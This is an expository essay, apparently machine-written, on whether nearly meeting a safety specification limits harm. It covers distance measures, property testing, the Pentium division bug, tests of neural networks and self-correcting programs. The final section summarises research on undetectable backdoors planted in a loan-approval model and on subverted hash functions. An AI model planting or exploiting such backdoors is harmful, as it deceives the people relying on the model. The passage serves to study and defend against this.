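# When nearly meeting a safety specification is nearly as good as meeting it, and when it is not

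## What it means to be close to a specification

A safety specification describes which behaviours of a system are acceptable. Engineers write specifications for aircraft, railway crossings and medical pumps, and some researchers want them for AI too. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) proposes describing an AI system's acceptable effects mathematically and proving that the system stays within them or, failing a proof, putting an upper bound on the probability that it does not.

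Large systems rarely meet a specification exactly, and when one does, it may be impossible to prove. Several fields therefore measure how far a system falls short. Property testing estimates how many answers are wrong, robustness certification measures how much an input has to change before the answer becomes wrong, and runtime verification checks a system as it runs and can measure how badly it breaks a rule. These measurements help with safety only to the extent that a small shortfall comes with little harm. It often does, but it can also come with great harm, depending on the specification and how the shortfall is measured.

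### Specifications and distances

Formally, a specification is the set P of all objects that count as acceptable. An object satisfies the specification when it belongs to P. Computer scientists also call such a set a property.

The objects can be functions, which give one output for each input. ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for aircraft, consists of 45 neural networks that take in the relative position and speed of two aircraft and score five possible advisories, including "strong left" and "clear of conflict". In *SpecRepair*, Bauer-Marquart, Boetius and colleagues (2021) write each safety requirement for these networks as a pair of sets, X and Y, and require the output to lie in Y for every input in X. One requirement is that the score for "clear of conflict" stays at or below 1,500 whenever the other aircraft is distant and much slower. P is then the set of all networks that meet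 this requirement on every input in X.

For a system that runs over time, the natural object to study is a trace, the sequence of the system's states. In *Defining Liveness*, Alpern and Schneider (1985) define a property as a set of infinite sequences of states, and a program has the property when every sequence it can produce is in the set. One example is the rule that two processes never execute their critical sections (code that only one of them may run at a time) simultaneously. Alpern and Schneider call a property a "safety property" if any trace that breaks it does so at an identifiable moment and nothing later can undo the violation. A finite beginning of a trace is therefore enough to show that the trace breaks a safety property, which is how *The Infinite, in Finite Time* (2026) restates the definition. Dalrymple and colleagues use "safety" more broadly, for the most important requirements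 on a system's behaviour, and "safety specification" has this broader sense.

Some systems act partly at random. We can describe their behaviour with a policy, a rule that gives the probability of each action in each situation. A driving policy might brake at an amber light with probability 0.95 and drive on with probability 0.05. A specification could be the set of all policies that give probability zero to driving on at red.

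Now suppose that d(x, y) measures how much two objects x and y differ. The distance from x to the property P is the distance from x to the nearest acceptable object:

d(x, P) = inf { d(x, y) : y ∈ P }

The infimum, "inf", is the largest number that none of the distances d(x, y) falls below. If some acceptable object is nearest, it is simply the minimum. Goldreich (2016), in *Notes for the first lecture in a course on Property Testing*, applies the definition to functions and takes d(x, y) to be the share of inputs on which the two functions differ. Xiang, Lanotte and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Robustness in Cyber-Physical Systems under Sensor Attacks*, apply it to the states of physical systems, with ordinary straight-line distance. One of their examples is a cooling system whose temperature must not exceed 105 degrees, so a state of 107 degrees is at distance 2. (If the rule were "below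 105", a state of exactly 105 would break it and still be at distance zero, because acceptable states come as close to it as one likes. Distance zero guarantees compliance only when P contains its own boundary.)

*A Generic Approach to Quantitative Verification* (Fahrenberg, 2022) shows why a number is useful with the example of a railway crossing whose gates have to close 60 seconds before the train arrives. One design guarantees 58 seconds and another only 1. A yes-or-no check rejects both, while a simple distance puts them 2 and 59 seconds from the specification, so an engineer can see which is nearly right. But whether 58 seconds is acceptable depends on how long a slow lorry needs to clear the tracks, which no distance between designs measures. Fahrenberg leaves the interpretation of the numbers to the application.

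### Harm and the proportional bound

Harm, the loss that results from using an object in its actual setting, is different from distance to the specification, and any link between the two needs an argument. In a column for *Communications of the ACM*, the safety engineer Nancy Leveson compares firing a gun in an empty desert with firing the same gun in a crowded mall. The gun is equally reliable in both places, and whether anyone gets hurt depends only on the surroundings. *Towards Safe World Models* (Yu, 2026) makes a similar distinction for world models, which are programs that predict the results of an agent's actions. Accurate prediction does not establish safety, because an error in memory, planning or execution can still lead to an unsafe decision.

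The most useful link would be a proportional bound, a guarantee that for every object x

harm(x) ≤ L · d(x, P)

for some fixed constant L. Halving the distance would then halve the greatest harm that could follow. Whether such a bound holds, with an L small enough to use, is the central question about any approximate guarantee of safety.

The bound can hold only if the specification is right, because at distance zero the right-hand side is zero, so every acceptable object must be harmless. Leveson doubts that this is the usual case. In her experience, "virtually all accidents involving software stem from unsafe requirements", and the software met those requirements. Dalrymple and colleagues likewise warn of a gap between what designers specify and what they intend. If acceptable objects can do harm up to some level h, the best bound one can hope for is harm(x) ≤ h + L · d(x, P), and reducing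 the distance to zero does not reduce h.

When acceptable objects are harmless, the proportional bound holds if the harm of any two objects differs by at most L times the distance between them. Mathematicians call this condition Lipschitz continuity. *Abstract Lipschitz Continuity* (Campion, Mastroeni and colleagues, 2026) describes it as a guarantee that a function's output changes at most linearly with its input. Any acceptable y has zero harm, so the harm of x is at most L · d(x, y). Since this is true for every acceptable y, the harm of x is at most L times the distance from x to the set of acceptable objects.

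Ordinary continuity would not be enough. It means that harm approaches zero as the distance from the specification does, but it sets no rate, so harm could still be severe at every distance engineers can reach in practice. *A non-local method for robustness analysis of floating point programs* (2012) gives much the same reason for considering continuity too weak a notion of robustness for programs.

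The size of L matters as much as its existence. If a system has finitely many inputs and can do at most H harm, some L always exists. For example, if the smallest possible non-zero distance is one in a million, L = 1,000,000 × H satisfies the inequality for every object. This bound is correct but useless, because it allows the maximum harm H for even the smallest departure from the specification. L is useful only if multiplying it by an achievable distance gives less harm than people are prepared to accept.

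A property is brittle, under a given measure of distance, if large harm is possible at arbitrarily small distances from it. A clean example, which Goldreich uses for another purpose, is the set of bit strings with an even number of ones. Flipping any single bit moves a string into or out of this set, so every string of n bits is within 1/n of the property. Suppose a receiving device discards every message with an odd number of ones. Half of all million-bit strings fail, and each is one flipped bit away from passing, a distance of one in a million. For longer messages the distance is smaller but the failure is just as complete, so no single L works for all lengths.

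Property testing looks for fast algorithms, called testers, that distinguish objects with a property from objects ε-far from it, meaning those that differ from every object with the property on more than a fraction ε of inputs. Goldreich lists several situations in which this coarse distinction is useful. In one, objects close to having the property are almost as useful as objects that have it. He treats this as true only of some applications, so it has to be checked for each.

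### Two dosing controllers

For example, a drug pump's controller might receive one of 1,000,000 possible sensor readings and return a dose, which must never exceed 10 units. P is the set of all functions from readings to doses that return at most 10 units for every reading.

Controller A returns 10.1 units on every reading. Controller B returns 1,000 units on one reading and an acceptable dose on the other 999,999. The nearest acceptable function to each is the same controller with every dose above 10 lowered to exactly 10. This changes A by 0.1 units on every reading and B by 990 units on one.

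| Measure of distance | Controller A | Controller B | Closer to the specification |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of wrong answers | 100% | 0.0001% | B |
| Largest excess | 0.1 units | 990 units | A |
| Average excess, uniformly random readings | 0.1 units | about 0.001 units | B |

The last figure for B is 990 divided by 1,000,000, or 0.00099. B is a million times closer than A by share of wrong answers and about a hundred times closer by average excess, but A is 9,900 times closer than B by largest excess. All three are reasonable measures of distance to the same set, and they do not all rank the controllers in the same order.

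The example also gives values for L. Let harm be the largest overdose that a patient could receive. If distance is the largest excess, it equals the harm, so L is 1. If distance is the share of wrong answers, controller B requires L to be at least 990 divided by one millionth, or 990 million. To promise an overdose of at most 1 unit from that bound, an engineer would have to show that no more than about one answer in 990 million is wrong. Since there are only a million readings, the controller could not give any wrong answers.

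If harm is instead the average overdose over uniformly random readings, and the pump cannot deliver more than 1,000 units, the share of wrong answers works quite well as a measure of closeness. L is 990, so a controller with one wrong answer in a million has an average overdose of at most 0.00099 units. A mechanical stop at 12 units would reduce L to 2.

Even so, an average can hide rare, large errors. If a pump takes one random reading per second, B's fault appears about once every eleven and a half days. A hospital group that runs 10,000 of these pumps should expect a dose of 1,000 units from one of them about every 100 seconds.

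### Four choices in any distance

Anyone who picks a distance measure makes four choices, often without noticing: which things to compare, whether to average the differences or take the largest, who or what selects the inputs, and how loss grows with the size of an error.

The dosing table compares answers, but one can also compare inputs. Suppose the readings lie in order on a scale and B's bad reading is number 500,000. A true reading of 499,999 is then one step from a dose a hundred times the limit, while a reading of 1 is far from it. A classifier's certified radius, the distance around an input within which its answer provably does not change, measures this kind of closeness. For systems that run over time, one compares traces. The robustness degree, for example, measures how far a trace can move before the verdict on it changes. For policies, one compares probabilities, and two policies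 that differ by one in a million in the probability of a single action are close, whatever that action is. One can also compare the goal a system pursues with the goal its designers had in mind.

We must also decide which features of these objects should count. Campion and colleagues imagine a malware detector that looks for the letter "a", standing for a malicious pattern. Judged by length, the files "aaaa" and "bbbb" are identical, though one contains the pattern four times and the other not at all. Closeness also depends on how the objects are written down. Goldreich points out that rewriting every object in a good error-correcting code spreads any difference over much of the text, so that no two different objects are close any more.

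Averaging and maximising can rank violations differently over time, just as they can across readings. For example, suppose the water in a tank must stay below a line for 100 seconds. In one run it is 0.1 cm too high throughout, and in another it is 5 cm too high for a single second. The first run has the smaller maximum excess (0.1 against 5) but the larger sum over all seconds (10 against 5). Counting the bad seconds gives 100 against 1. That count is the natural measure for safety properties according to *How to Handle Assumptions in Synthesis* (2014), but it ignores how far the water is above the line. If the first run went on forever, its largest excess would still be 0.1, but its sum would be infinite. Some researchers therefore discount later moments, for instance by multiplying the excess at each successive second by a further factor of 0.9, which brings the infinite sum down to 1.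 Fahrenberg shows that, in the systems he studies, discounting keeps the summed and largest-difference distances within a constant factor of each other. Without discounting, there is no such factor.

The average in the dosing table assumes that all readings are equally likely. Most research on property testing makes the same assumption, although Goldreich notes in *A Brief Introduction to Property Testing* that any other distribution can be used instead. A different distribution can change the average greatly. Suppose that B's bad reading is the value the sensor sends when its cable works loose, and that this accounts for 1% of readings in a busy ward. B's average excess is then 9.9 units, 99 times that of A, even though the controller has not changed. Test results also depend on the distribution. Dalrymple and colleagues give the example of an autonomous vehicle that drives a million miles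 safely, after which human drivers get used to such vehicles and drive more aggressively around them. The million miles are then weak evidence that the vehicle is safe under the new conditions.

Sometimes the selector is an adversary, a person or process that picks inputs to bring about the worst result. Xiang and colleagues describe a car travelling at 100 km/h that must start braking by the time an obstacle is 40 metres away, and that actually starts at 60 metres. An attacker who can shift the distance reading by 10 metres delays the braking until 50 metres, which is still safe with 10 metres to spare. A shift of 30 metres would delay it until 30 metres, which is too late. An adversary who controls the reading can also make B give 1,000 units every time, so that its average excess equals its largest excess. Theorists also assume an adversary when nobody means any harm, because a guarantee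 against the worst input holds for every distribution of inputs, including one that nobody foresaw.

Changing how loss grows with the size of an error can reverse the ranking, even if the inputs stay the same. If the readings are still uniformly random but damage grows with the square of the overdose, A's average loss is 0.1 squared, or 0.01, and B's is 990 squared divided by a million, or about 0.98, which is nearly a hundred times worse. If the drug does no damage below 50 units, A is harmless. If every dose above 10 units does the same injury, A injures every patient and B injures one in a million, so the share of wrong answers is the right measure. The largest excess is misleading in that last case, because a controller that gives 10.0001 units on every reading is only 0.0001 from the specification but injures everyone.

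## Property testing and the share of wrong answers

The share of wrong answers is often the easiest of these distances to estimate, because it only requires running the system on random inputs and counting how often it fails. A tester for a property P also relies on random sampling. It queries an object in a few places (for a function, the values at a few inputs) and then accepts or rejects the object. Given a number ε, it must accept every object in P with probability at least 2/3 and reject every object that is ε-far from P with probability at least 2/3. It may give either answer for objects outside P but within ε of it.

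The figure 2/3 is a convention. Anyone who wants more certainty can run the tester 101 times and take the majority answer, which brings the chance of a mistake below one in a thousand. Repetition doesn't help with objects that lack the property but are close to having it. Moshkovitz and Minton (2010) explain why in *Linearity Testing*, using a polynomial p of low degree in several variables over a finite number system, such as the integers modulo 101. Adding 1 to the value of p at a single point x₀ gives a new function p′. If p′ were also a low-degree polynomial, the difference p′ − p would be one too. But that difference is zero everywhere except at x₀, and a non-zero polynomial of degree d is zero on at most d/101 of the points. So p′ is not a low-degree polynomial, and a tester can distinguish it from p only by querying x₀.

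If a tester makes q queries to a function on ℓ points, there is always some point x₀ that it queries with probability at most q/ℓ. Three variables modulo 101 give 1,030,301 points, so 100 queries miss the altered point x₀ more than 99.99% of the time. The same reasoning applies to functions other than polynomials. Dosing controller B, which has one bad reading in a million, passes 100 random tests about 99.99% of the time.

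### The linearity test

The standard example of a tester is the linearity test of Blum, Luby and Rubinfeld. It applies to functions f that take n bits and return one bit. Such a function is linear if f(x) + f(y) = f(x + y) for all x and y, with addition modulo 2 in each position. This is the same as saying that f returns the parity (odd or even) of the number of ones in some fixed subset of the input bits. The test has three steps:

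1. Choose x and y independently and uniformly at random.
2. Query f at x, at y and at x + y.
3. Accept if f(x) + f(y) = f(x + y), and reject otherwise.

Two queries would be too few, because any pair of answers at two different non-zero points fits some linear function. A linear function always passes the test. For a function at distance δ from the nearest linear function, the rejection rate closely tracks δ.

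The test rejects f with probability at most 3δ. Each of the three query points is uniformly random on its own, so f differs from its nearest linear function there with probability δ. The test can reject only if f differs from that linear function at one or more of the three points.

The probability that the test rejects is also at least δ. Bellare and colleagues established this bound, and Raskhodnikova proves it in *Sublinear Algorithms*. For each linear function S, let c(S) be the share of inputs on which f agrees with S minus the share on which it disagrees, which equals 1 minus twice the distance from f to S. Fourier analysis shows that the squares of all the c(S) add up to 1 and that the test accepts with probability ½ + ½ Σ c(S)³. No c(S) exceeds 1 − 2δ, so the sum of the cubes is at most 1 − 2δ times the sum of the squares, which is 1 − 2δ. The test therefore accepts with probability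 at most ½ + ½(1 − 2δ) = 1 − δ.

So if the test rejects 2% of the time, f is wrong on between 0.67% and 2% of inputs. Repeating the test 2/ε times is enough to reject an ε-far function with probability 2/3, since such a function passes every repetition with probability at most (1 − ε)^(2/ε), which is less than 0.14. For ε = 1%, that means 200 repetitions and 600 queries, whether f has a thousand inputs or 2¹⁰⁰⁰.

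"Wrong" here means different from the nearest linear function, which need not be the one the designers wanted. Any two different linear functions disagree on exactly half of all inputs, so a program that perfectly computes the wrong parity always passes the test but disagrees with the intended function half the time. The close link between rejection and distance also depends on the setting. Moshkovitz and Minton prove a weaker bound, that the rejection rate is at least the smaller of 2/9 and δ/2. Their majority-vote argument also gives a way to repair nearly linear programs. In other number systems, the rate can be as low as 2/9 even for a function far from linear. Modulo 9, the function that rounds a number to the nearest multiple of 3 differs from every linear function on at least 2/3 of inputs, but the test rejects it only 2/9 of the time.

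### From clean tests to a bound on loss

Many safety specifications restrict each answer separately, such as "never more than 10 units". The distance to such a specification is the share of inputs that get a forbidden answer, and the obvious tester runs the system on random inputs and checks for forbidden answers. If that share is ε or more, the probability that N independent tests find none is at most (1 − ε)^N, which is less than e^(−εN). This bound falls to 5% when N is about 3/ε (3 is the natural logarithm of 20, rounded). So 3,000 tests without a failure support a failure rate below one in a thousand at 95% confidence, and supporting a rate below one in a million takes 3 million. The 95% means that a system with a failure rate of ε or more would pass every test at most one time in twenty. It is not the probability that this particular system's failure rate is below ε, which also depends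 on how common bad systems are.

If acceptable answers cause no loss and a wrong answer causes a loss of at most H, then a failure rate of at most ε keeps the expected loss per use to at most εH. The expected loss is the sum, over all inputs, of each input's probability times the loss there, and only inputs with wrong answers, whose total probability is at most ε, contribute to it. This is a proportional bound with L = H. Together with the testing rule, it means that N clean tests support an expected loss of at most 3H/N per use. For example, if the worst possible error costs $1 million, 3,000 clean tests support an expected loss of at most $1,000 per use.

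The bound holds for inputs from the tested distribution. If no input is more than k times as likely in use as it was in testing, the expected loss is at most kεH, which may still be good enough. If inputs can occur in use that the tests could never have produced, no such k exists and the tests support no bound. The bound also applies to the average loss per use, so rare failures will still occur when the system is used many times, as with the hospital group's pumps.

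Real systems have small known faults, and an ordinary tester may reject an object for a single one. As Raskhodnikova defines it, a tolerant tester must accept every object within ε₁ of the property and reject every object further than ε₂ from it, each with probability at least 2/3. This amounts to estimating the object's distance from the property. When the specification restricts each answer separately, tolerance requires relatively few extra tests, because the tester can count failures. For example, allowing one failure in the test campaign raises the number of tests needed for 95% confidence from about 3/ε to about 4.7/ε.

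For properties that tie many answers together, tolerance can require many more queries or samples. Parnas, Ron and Rubinfeld showed that testers that query uniformly random places are automatically slightly tolerant, but according to *Junta Distance Approximation with Sub-Exponential Queries* (2021), greater tolerance usually requires an entirely new algorithm. *Identity testing under label mismatch* (2021) reports that checking whether a random source with n possible outcomes follows a given distribution takes on the order of √n samples with an ordinary tester and n/log n with a tolerant one. For a million outcomes, that is roughly 1,000 samples against 72,000, ignoring constant factors. According to *On Efficient Distance Approximation for Graph Properties* (2020), some properties of Boolean functions have testers whose number of queries depends only on ε, but no tolerant testers for which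 this is true.

### The Pentium division bug

The Pentium, a processor Intel was selling in 1994, sometimes divided wrongly, and its errors show how much depends on the tested distribution. Gwennap's *How Bad Is the Pentium FPU Bug?* explains that the chip worked out each quotient two bits at a time by looking up guesses in a table, from which Intel had omitted five entries. (According to *Intel's $475 million error* (2024), 16 entries were missing, but only five of them could cause errors.) The chip went wrong only when the divisor began with one of five bit patterns followed by a long run of ones, and even then only for some dividends. In the best-known example, dividing 4,195,835 by 3,145,727 and then multiplying by 3,145,727 gave 4,195,579 instead of 4,195,835.

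Sharangpani and Barton's *Statistical analysis of floating point flaw in the Pentium processor* (1994), an Intel white paper, estimated that about one division in 9 billion is wrong if every bit pattern is equally likely. It calculated that a spreadsheet user doing 1,000 divisions a day would meet an error once in 27,000 years, though 9 billion divisions at that rate would take nearer 25,000 years. Two weeks later, IBM Research (1994) put the figure at once every 24 days.

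The two estimates differ by a factor of about 375,000, mostly because IBM assumed 4.2 million divisions a day, 4,200 times as many as Intel. The remaining factor of 90 comes from different assumptions about which numbers people divide. IBM's researchers noticed that ordinary decimal arithmetic produces the dangerous divisors surprisingly often. For example, a computer that subtracts 1.1 from 4.1 stores a number very slightly below 3, which in binary has a long run of ones. Divisors with one of the five patterns followed by 32 ones make up about one in 13 billion random bit patterns, but the researchers found that they made up between one in 3,000 and one in 250 results of simple decimal calculations. IBM settled on one bad divisor in 1,000 and, for each of those, one bad dividend in 100,000, which gives one wrong division in 100 million.

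Gwennap thought this far too pessimistic. Most numbers in real calculations are whole numbers, which cannot trigger the bug directly, so he took one in 100 million as an extreme upper bound. He found the 4.2 million divisions a day even less believable, because a spreadsheet mostly repeats the same divisions each time it recalculates. He seems right about the volume, but one in 100 million is not an upper bound for every kind of work. In *Anatomy of the Pentium Bug*, Pratt (1995) tried dividing "bruised" integers, which are whole numbers below 100 with a millionth subtracted, and got an error about once in 400 divisions.

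| Numbers divided | One error in | Time between errors at 1,000 divisions a day |
|---|---|---|
| Random bit patterns (Intel) | 9 billion | about 25,000 years |
| Results of simple decimal arithmetic (IBM) | 100 million | about 270 years |
| Divisors such as 2.9999995 (the chip designer Tim Coe, in Gwennap) | 200,000 | 200 days |
| Bruised whole numbers below 100 (Pratt) | 400 | under 10 hours |

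The chip is the same in every row, but the failure rate, and with it the bound εH, changes by a factor of more than 20 million. Pratt told the Stanford University News Service that the error rate was "extraordinarily dependent on the application", and Edelman (1997), who analysed the flaw mathematically in *SIAM Review*, wrote that evaluating the risk to users "may very well be infeasible". H was just as uncertain, because the relative error, never much more than one part in 16,000, is invisible in a video game but could matter a great deal in an engineering calculation.

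Random testing would still have been a fairly practical way to find the bug. By the 3/ε rule, 27 billion random divisions would have exposed it with 95% probability. Pratt puts 9 billion at 75 minutes of division time, so one chip could have done all 27 billion in under four hours, given something reliable to check the quotients against. He also points out that hand-made test cases were likely to miss the bug, because engineers who believe that the chip can never reach a table entry will not write a test for that entry. Intel eventually replaced the chips on request and estimated the cost at $475 million. Blum and Wasserman (1996), in *Reflections on the Pentium division bug*, proposed building checkers and correctors into the hardware to catch such errors as the chip ran.

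### Representations that make everything close

The share of wrong answers has a clear meaning for functions, the only objects considered so far. For other objects, someone has to decide what to count, and a bad choice can make the distance small for every object.

A graph can represent interference between radio transmitters, with a vertex for each transmitter and an edge for each pair that would interfere on the same channel. If only two channels are available, a conflict-free assignment exists exactly when the graph is bipartite, meaning that its vertices split into two groups with no edge inside either group. In the dense-graph model of property testing, an algorithm reads the graph from a table with an entry for every pair of vertices, and the distance between two graphs on n vertices is the number of edges on which they differ, divided by n². Any graph with at most εn² edges is therefore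 ε-close to bipartite, because deleting all its edges makes it bipartite.

Suppose 999,999 transmitters are in separate groups of three, and all three in each group interfere with one another. No group has a conflict-free assignment. Deleting one edge per group would fix this. That is 333,333 edges out of a possible trillion or so, a distance of about one in three million, but it is one third of the 999,999 edges the graph actually has. A tester for the dense-graph model with any realistic ε can accept this network, and every other sparse one, without examining any of it. Connectedness has the same problem. Changing n edges is enough to connect or disconnect any graph, so every graph is within 1/n of being connected and within 1/n of being disconnected.

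Strings raise a similar problem. Gaudel, Lassaigne and colleagues (2013), in *Some approximations in Model Checking and Testing*, distinguish the density of errors over a system's inputs from the distance between a single input and the property. Two common measures of a single string's distance are Hamming distance, which counts the positions at which two strings of equal length differ, and edit distance, which counts the insertions, deletions and substitutions needed to turn one into the other. Suppose that a valve's log must alternate "open, close, open, close" for 1,000 entries, but the actual log reads "close, open, close, open" throughout. Every entry is wrong, so the Hamming distance is 100%. Removing the first entry and adding a "close" at the end repairs the log, so the edit distance is only 0.2%. Edit distance is the sensible measure if the log is just a list of events, because the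 recorder probably missed one. If each entry is a command for a particular second, the valve is open whenever it should be shut, so Hamming distance is more sensible.

How many queries a tester needs also depends on the property. *The Trichotomy of Regular Property Testing* (Bathie and Fijalkow, 2025) classifies regular languages, the sets of strings that a machine with fixed, finite memory can recognise, by the number of queries they need. Under Hamming distance, every such language falls into one of three classes. Trivial languages need no queries once the string is long enough, easy ones need on the order of 1/ε, and hard ones need on the order of log(1/ε)/ε. The class depends on the language's minimal "blocking sequences", patterns whose presence proves that a string is not in the language. A trivial language has none, an easy one has finitely many, and a hard one has infinitely many.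 The result covers testers that never reject a string in the language and that choose all their queries in advance. Bathie and Fijalkow conjecture the same classification for edit distance but do not prove it.

For safety, the worrying class is the trivial one, which includes the set of strings that begin with the letter a. If that letter stands for a brake check before departure, a million-entry log without the check is only one substitution away from acceptable, so a tester accepts it without reading it. Trivial languages can therefore be brittle, like the set of strings with an even number of ones.

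### Networks close to a trivial function

*Property Testing of Computational Networks* (Czumaj and Sohler, 2025) applies property testing to neural networks. The tester queries the network's weights instead of running the network. The basic network takes n bits and has one hidden layer of m units and a single output. Each hidden unit adds up its weighted inputs and replaces a negative total with zero. The network outputs 1 if the weighted sum of the hidden units is positive, and 0 otherwise. All weights lie between −1 and 1.

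They call a network (ε, δ)-close to a property if changing at most a share ε of the weights in each layer can produce a network that disagrees with some function in the property on at most a share δ of all 2ⁿ inputs. Otherwise, the network is (ε, δ)-far.

If an output of 1 stands for a forbidden command, the specification that a network never gives this command is the constant-0 function, which returns 0 on every input. Deciding exactly whether a network meets this specification is NP-hard, so probably no efficient method works for all networks. But Czumaj and Sohler give a tester for which the number of weights read depends only on ε and the permitted chance of error, not on the network's size. It picks some inputs and hidden units at random, tries every setting of the chosen inputs on this small subnetwork, and rejects if the output ever rises above a certain margin. Their theorem requires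 ε to lie between 1/m and ½ and δ to be at least e^(−n/16).

The constant is so large that, for ε = 0.1 and a one-in-three chance of error, the sample sizes in the proof are about 360 million inputs and 36 trillion hidden units, which is more units than any existing network has. The result is valuable for what it shows about alternatives, especially the usual method of running a network on random inputs.

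To make that comparison, Czumaj and Sohler construct a network with two groups of inputs. Each input in the first group pushes the output toward 1, and each input in the second, which is twice as large, pushes it toward 0 with twice the weight. The output is 1 only if the number of ones in the first group is more than double the number in the second. With a million inputs and an ε of four in a million, this happens on a share of at most e^(−2500) of all inputs. Random testing would in practice never find such an input, and in general the number of samples it needs grows exponentially with n. The weight-reading tester, by contrast, rejects the network with high probability once the network is large enough. Anyone who knows the design can make the network output 1 by setting the first group to all ones and the second to all zeros. The tiny share of wrong answers therefore offers no protection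 if the inputs come from an adversary, or just from an environment where they follow a regular pattern.

Czumaj and Sohler prove that testing is hard when δ is measured under whatever distribution the network will really face, if the tester does not know that distribution and can only draw samples from it. For every constant k above 1, testing for the constant-0 function then takes at least on the order of n^(1−1/k) queries, which is nearly proportional to the number of inputs. In the simplest version of the proof, the distribution switches on inputs in pairs that the tester does not know, and the tester gets no useful information until it happens to query both members of a pair.

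Their most striking result on the value of closeness is a structural theorem about networks with one hidden layer and one output. If δ is at most ½ and ε is at least as large as both 1/m and 2√(ln(2/δ)/n), every such network is (ε, δ)-close either to the constant-0 function or to the OR function, which returns 1 on every input except all zeros. This holds because the sum at the output is rarely far from its average on random inputs. Changing one input bit moves the sum by at most m, so deviations much larger than m√n are very rare. Rewriting a share ε of the hidden units moves the average by about εmn/2, which is enough to put nearly all inputs on the same side of zero. With a million input bits, at least 220 hidden units and δ = 1%, changing about 0.46% of the weights in each layer is enough.

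Consider a network that outputs 1, the forbidden command, whenever more of its first half-million inputs are on than of its second half-million. It does this on almost half of all inputs, but it is still close to the constant-0 function, because the average of its sum is exactly zero and a few edits push that average down. The bound δH applies to the edited network, not the one in use. Some specifications no longer rule anything out. For example, a function is monotone if switching an input on never turns the output from 1 to 0. The constant-0 function and OR are both monotone, so every network within the theorem's range is close to monotone, and a tester can accept it without reading any weights.

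### Property testers and aligned models

People do want real models to be monotonic. Overman, Vallon and Bayati (2024), in *Aligning Model Properties via Conformal Risk Control*, give the example of a model that predicts the survival of cancer patients, whose predictions should fall as the stage of the cancer rises. They define an aligned model as one that belongs to a chosen property P, and they use testers to bring an existing model closer to P without retraining it. They expect such corrections to remain necessary. They prove that, in a simplified neural network, more data and more parameters do not produce the desired property if the training labels are biased. In their simulations, a small fraction of biased labels was enough to prevent it.

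The method replaces each prediction with an interval around it. A tester then checks whether some function in P fits within the intervals. For example, if P requires that a certain feature not affect the prediction, the tester draws two data points and accepts if their intervals overlap. Each rejection counts as a loss of 1 and each acceptance as 0. Conformal risk control, a statistical procedure, widens the intervals until the losses on a set of calibration data are low enough. With 999 calibration examples and a target of 5%, it allows at most 49 rejections. If a new example comes from the same source as the calibration data, the expected rejection rate on it is then at most 5%, and the intervals contain a function that nearly has the property.

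This guarantee covers the intervals and doesn't change the model. Wide enough intervals can contain a function with almost any property, so their width shows how much precision the user gives up to get the guarantee. A doctor who reads only the model's single prediction may still see predicted survival rise with the stage of the cancer.

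## Repairing a program that is almost always right

A program that gives very few wrong answers can still do great harm if someone can steer it to the inputs where it fails. For some functions, though, we can work out the right answer at any input from the program's answers at other inputs, so a nearly correct program is about as good as a correct one.

### Self-correction

Suppose a program f should compute a linear function g, meaning that g(x + y) = g(x) + g(y) for all x and y, but f is wrong on an unknown share ε of inputs. To find g(x) for a particular x, we can choose r uniformly at random and compute f(x + r) − f(r). If f is right at both points, this equals g(x + r) − g(r), which is g(x) because g is linear.

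Since r is uniformly random, f is wrong at r with probability ε. The point x + r is also uniformly random, because adding a fixed x only shuffles the inputs, so f is wrong there with probability ε too. The two points depend on each other, but the probability that f is wrong at one or both is still at most the sum of the two probabilities, 2ε. The result is therefore right with probability at least 1 − 2ε for every x, including those where f itself is wrong.

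With ε = 5%, each try succeeds at least 90% of the time. If we make 25 tries, each with a new r, and take the majority answer, it can be wrong only if 13 or more tries fail, which has a probability of at most 1.6 in 10 million. This takes 50 runs of f. Rubinfeld and Rawangwong (2026), in *Randomness and Computation*, show that the number of tries grows only with the logarithm of 1/β, where β is the acceptable chance of a wrong answer.

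Without repair, the expected loss is guaranteed to be at most εH only for random inputs. An adversary who picks the input can cause the maximum loss H every time. After the 25 tries, the expected loss is at most 0.00000016 × H on every input, even if the adversary knows f completely, as long as they cannot predict r.

The method needs ε to be below one quarter. Rubinfeld and Rawangwong prove that at most one linear function can then be that close to f. At exactly one quarter, f can be equally close to two different parities, so f does not determine which one it was meant to compute. If f is closest to the wrong parity, self-correction produces that parity. This mistake is easy to catch because the repaired program disagrees with the intended function on half of all inputs, so it matches 20 known answers at random inputs only about once in a million times.

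### Random self-reducibility

The proof uses one fact about g, that its value at any point can be computed from its values at random points, which computer scientists call random self-reducibility. Erata, Chiu and colleagues (2024), in *Systematic Use of Random Self-Reducibility against Physical Attacks*, also require combining the random values to be faster than computing the function itself. The random points need not be independent. Blum, Luby and Rubinfeld, who devised the linearity test, showed that every random self-reducible function has a self-corrector.

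Polynomials of low degree have it. If p has degree 2, for example, then

p(x) = 3p(x + r) − 3p(x + 2r) + p(x + 3r)

for every r. This formula deals with the altered polynomial from the previous section, which differs from p at a single point x₀ out of 1,030,301. At x₀, the formula queries three other points unless r happens to be zero, so a single try gives the right value with probability 1,030,300/1,030,301. A tester cannot find the fault without enormous effort, but the repair works without finding it.

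Erata and colleagues use the same idea to protect cryptographic chips from attackers who cause miscalculations by disturbing the power supply. They replace each sensitive operation, such as a multiplication modulo a large number, with several computations on randomised inputs and take the majority result. Each operation needs a suitable formula. *Learning Randomized Reductions* (2024) describes how to find one automatically by running a program on random values, fitting candidate formulas to the results and formally verifying them.

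Many functions have no such formula. Suppose someone fills a table with a million random numbers and one entry later changes. The other 999,999 entries contain no information about its original value, so no procedure that only reads the table can restore it.

Even then, a weaker repair is sometimes enough. Computers often scramble stored passwords with a hash function whose outputs should look random. In *Correcting Subverted Random Oracles*, Russell, Tang and colleagues (2024) consider a hash function that someone has altered on a tiny share of inputs, so that anyone who knows a secret string can log in without the password. They combine the function's outputs at many randomly shifted inputs and prove that the result behaves like a random function everywhere, even if the attacker learns the shifts afterwards. The repaired function differs from the original, which is fine for passwords because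 they need only unpredictable outputs. The method would not help with a table of drug doses, where the repair must recover the original values.

### Faults that nobody can detect

Being able to repair a model without first detecting its fault matters most when the fault is impossible to detect. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) describes a hypothetical bank that pays another company to train a model for approving loans. The company builds in a hidden fault, called a backdoor. Using a secret key, it can then change a few details of any application so that the model approves it.

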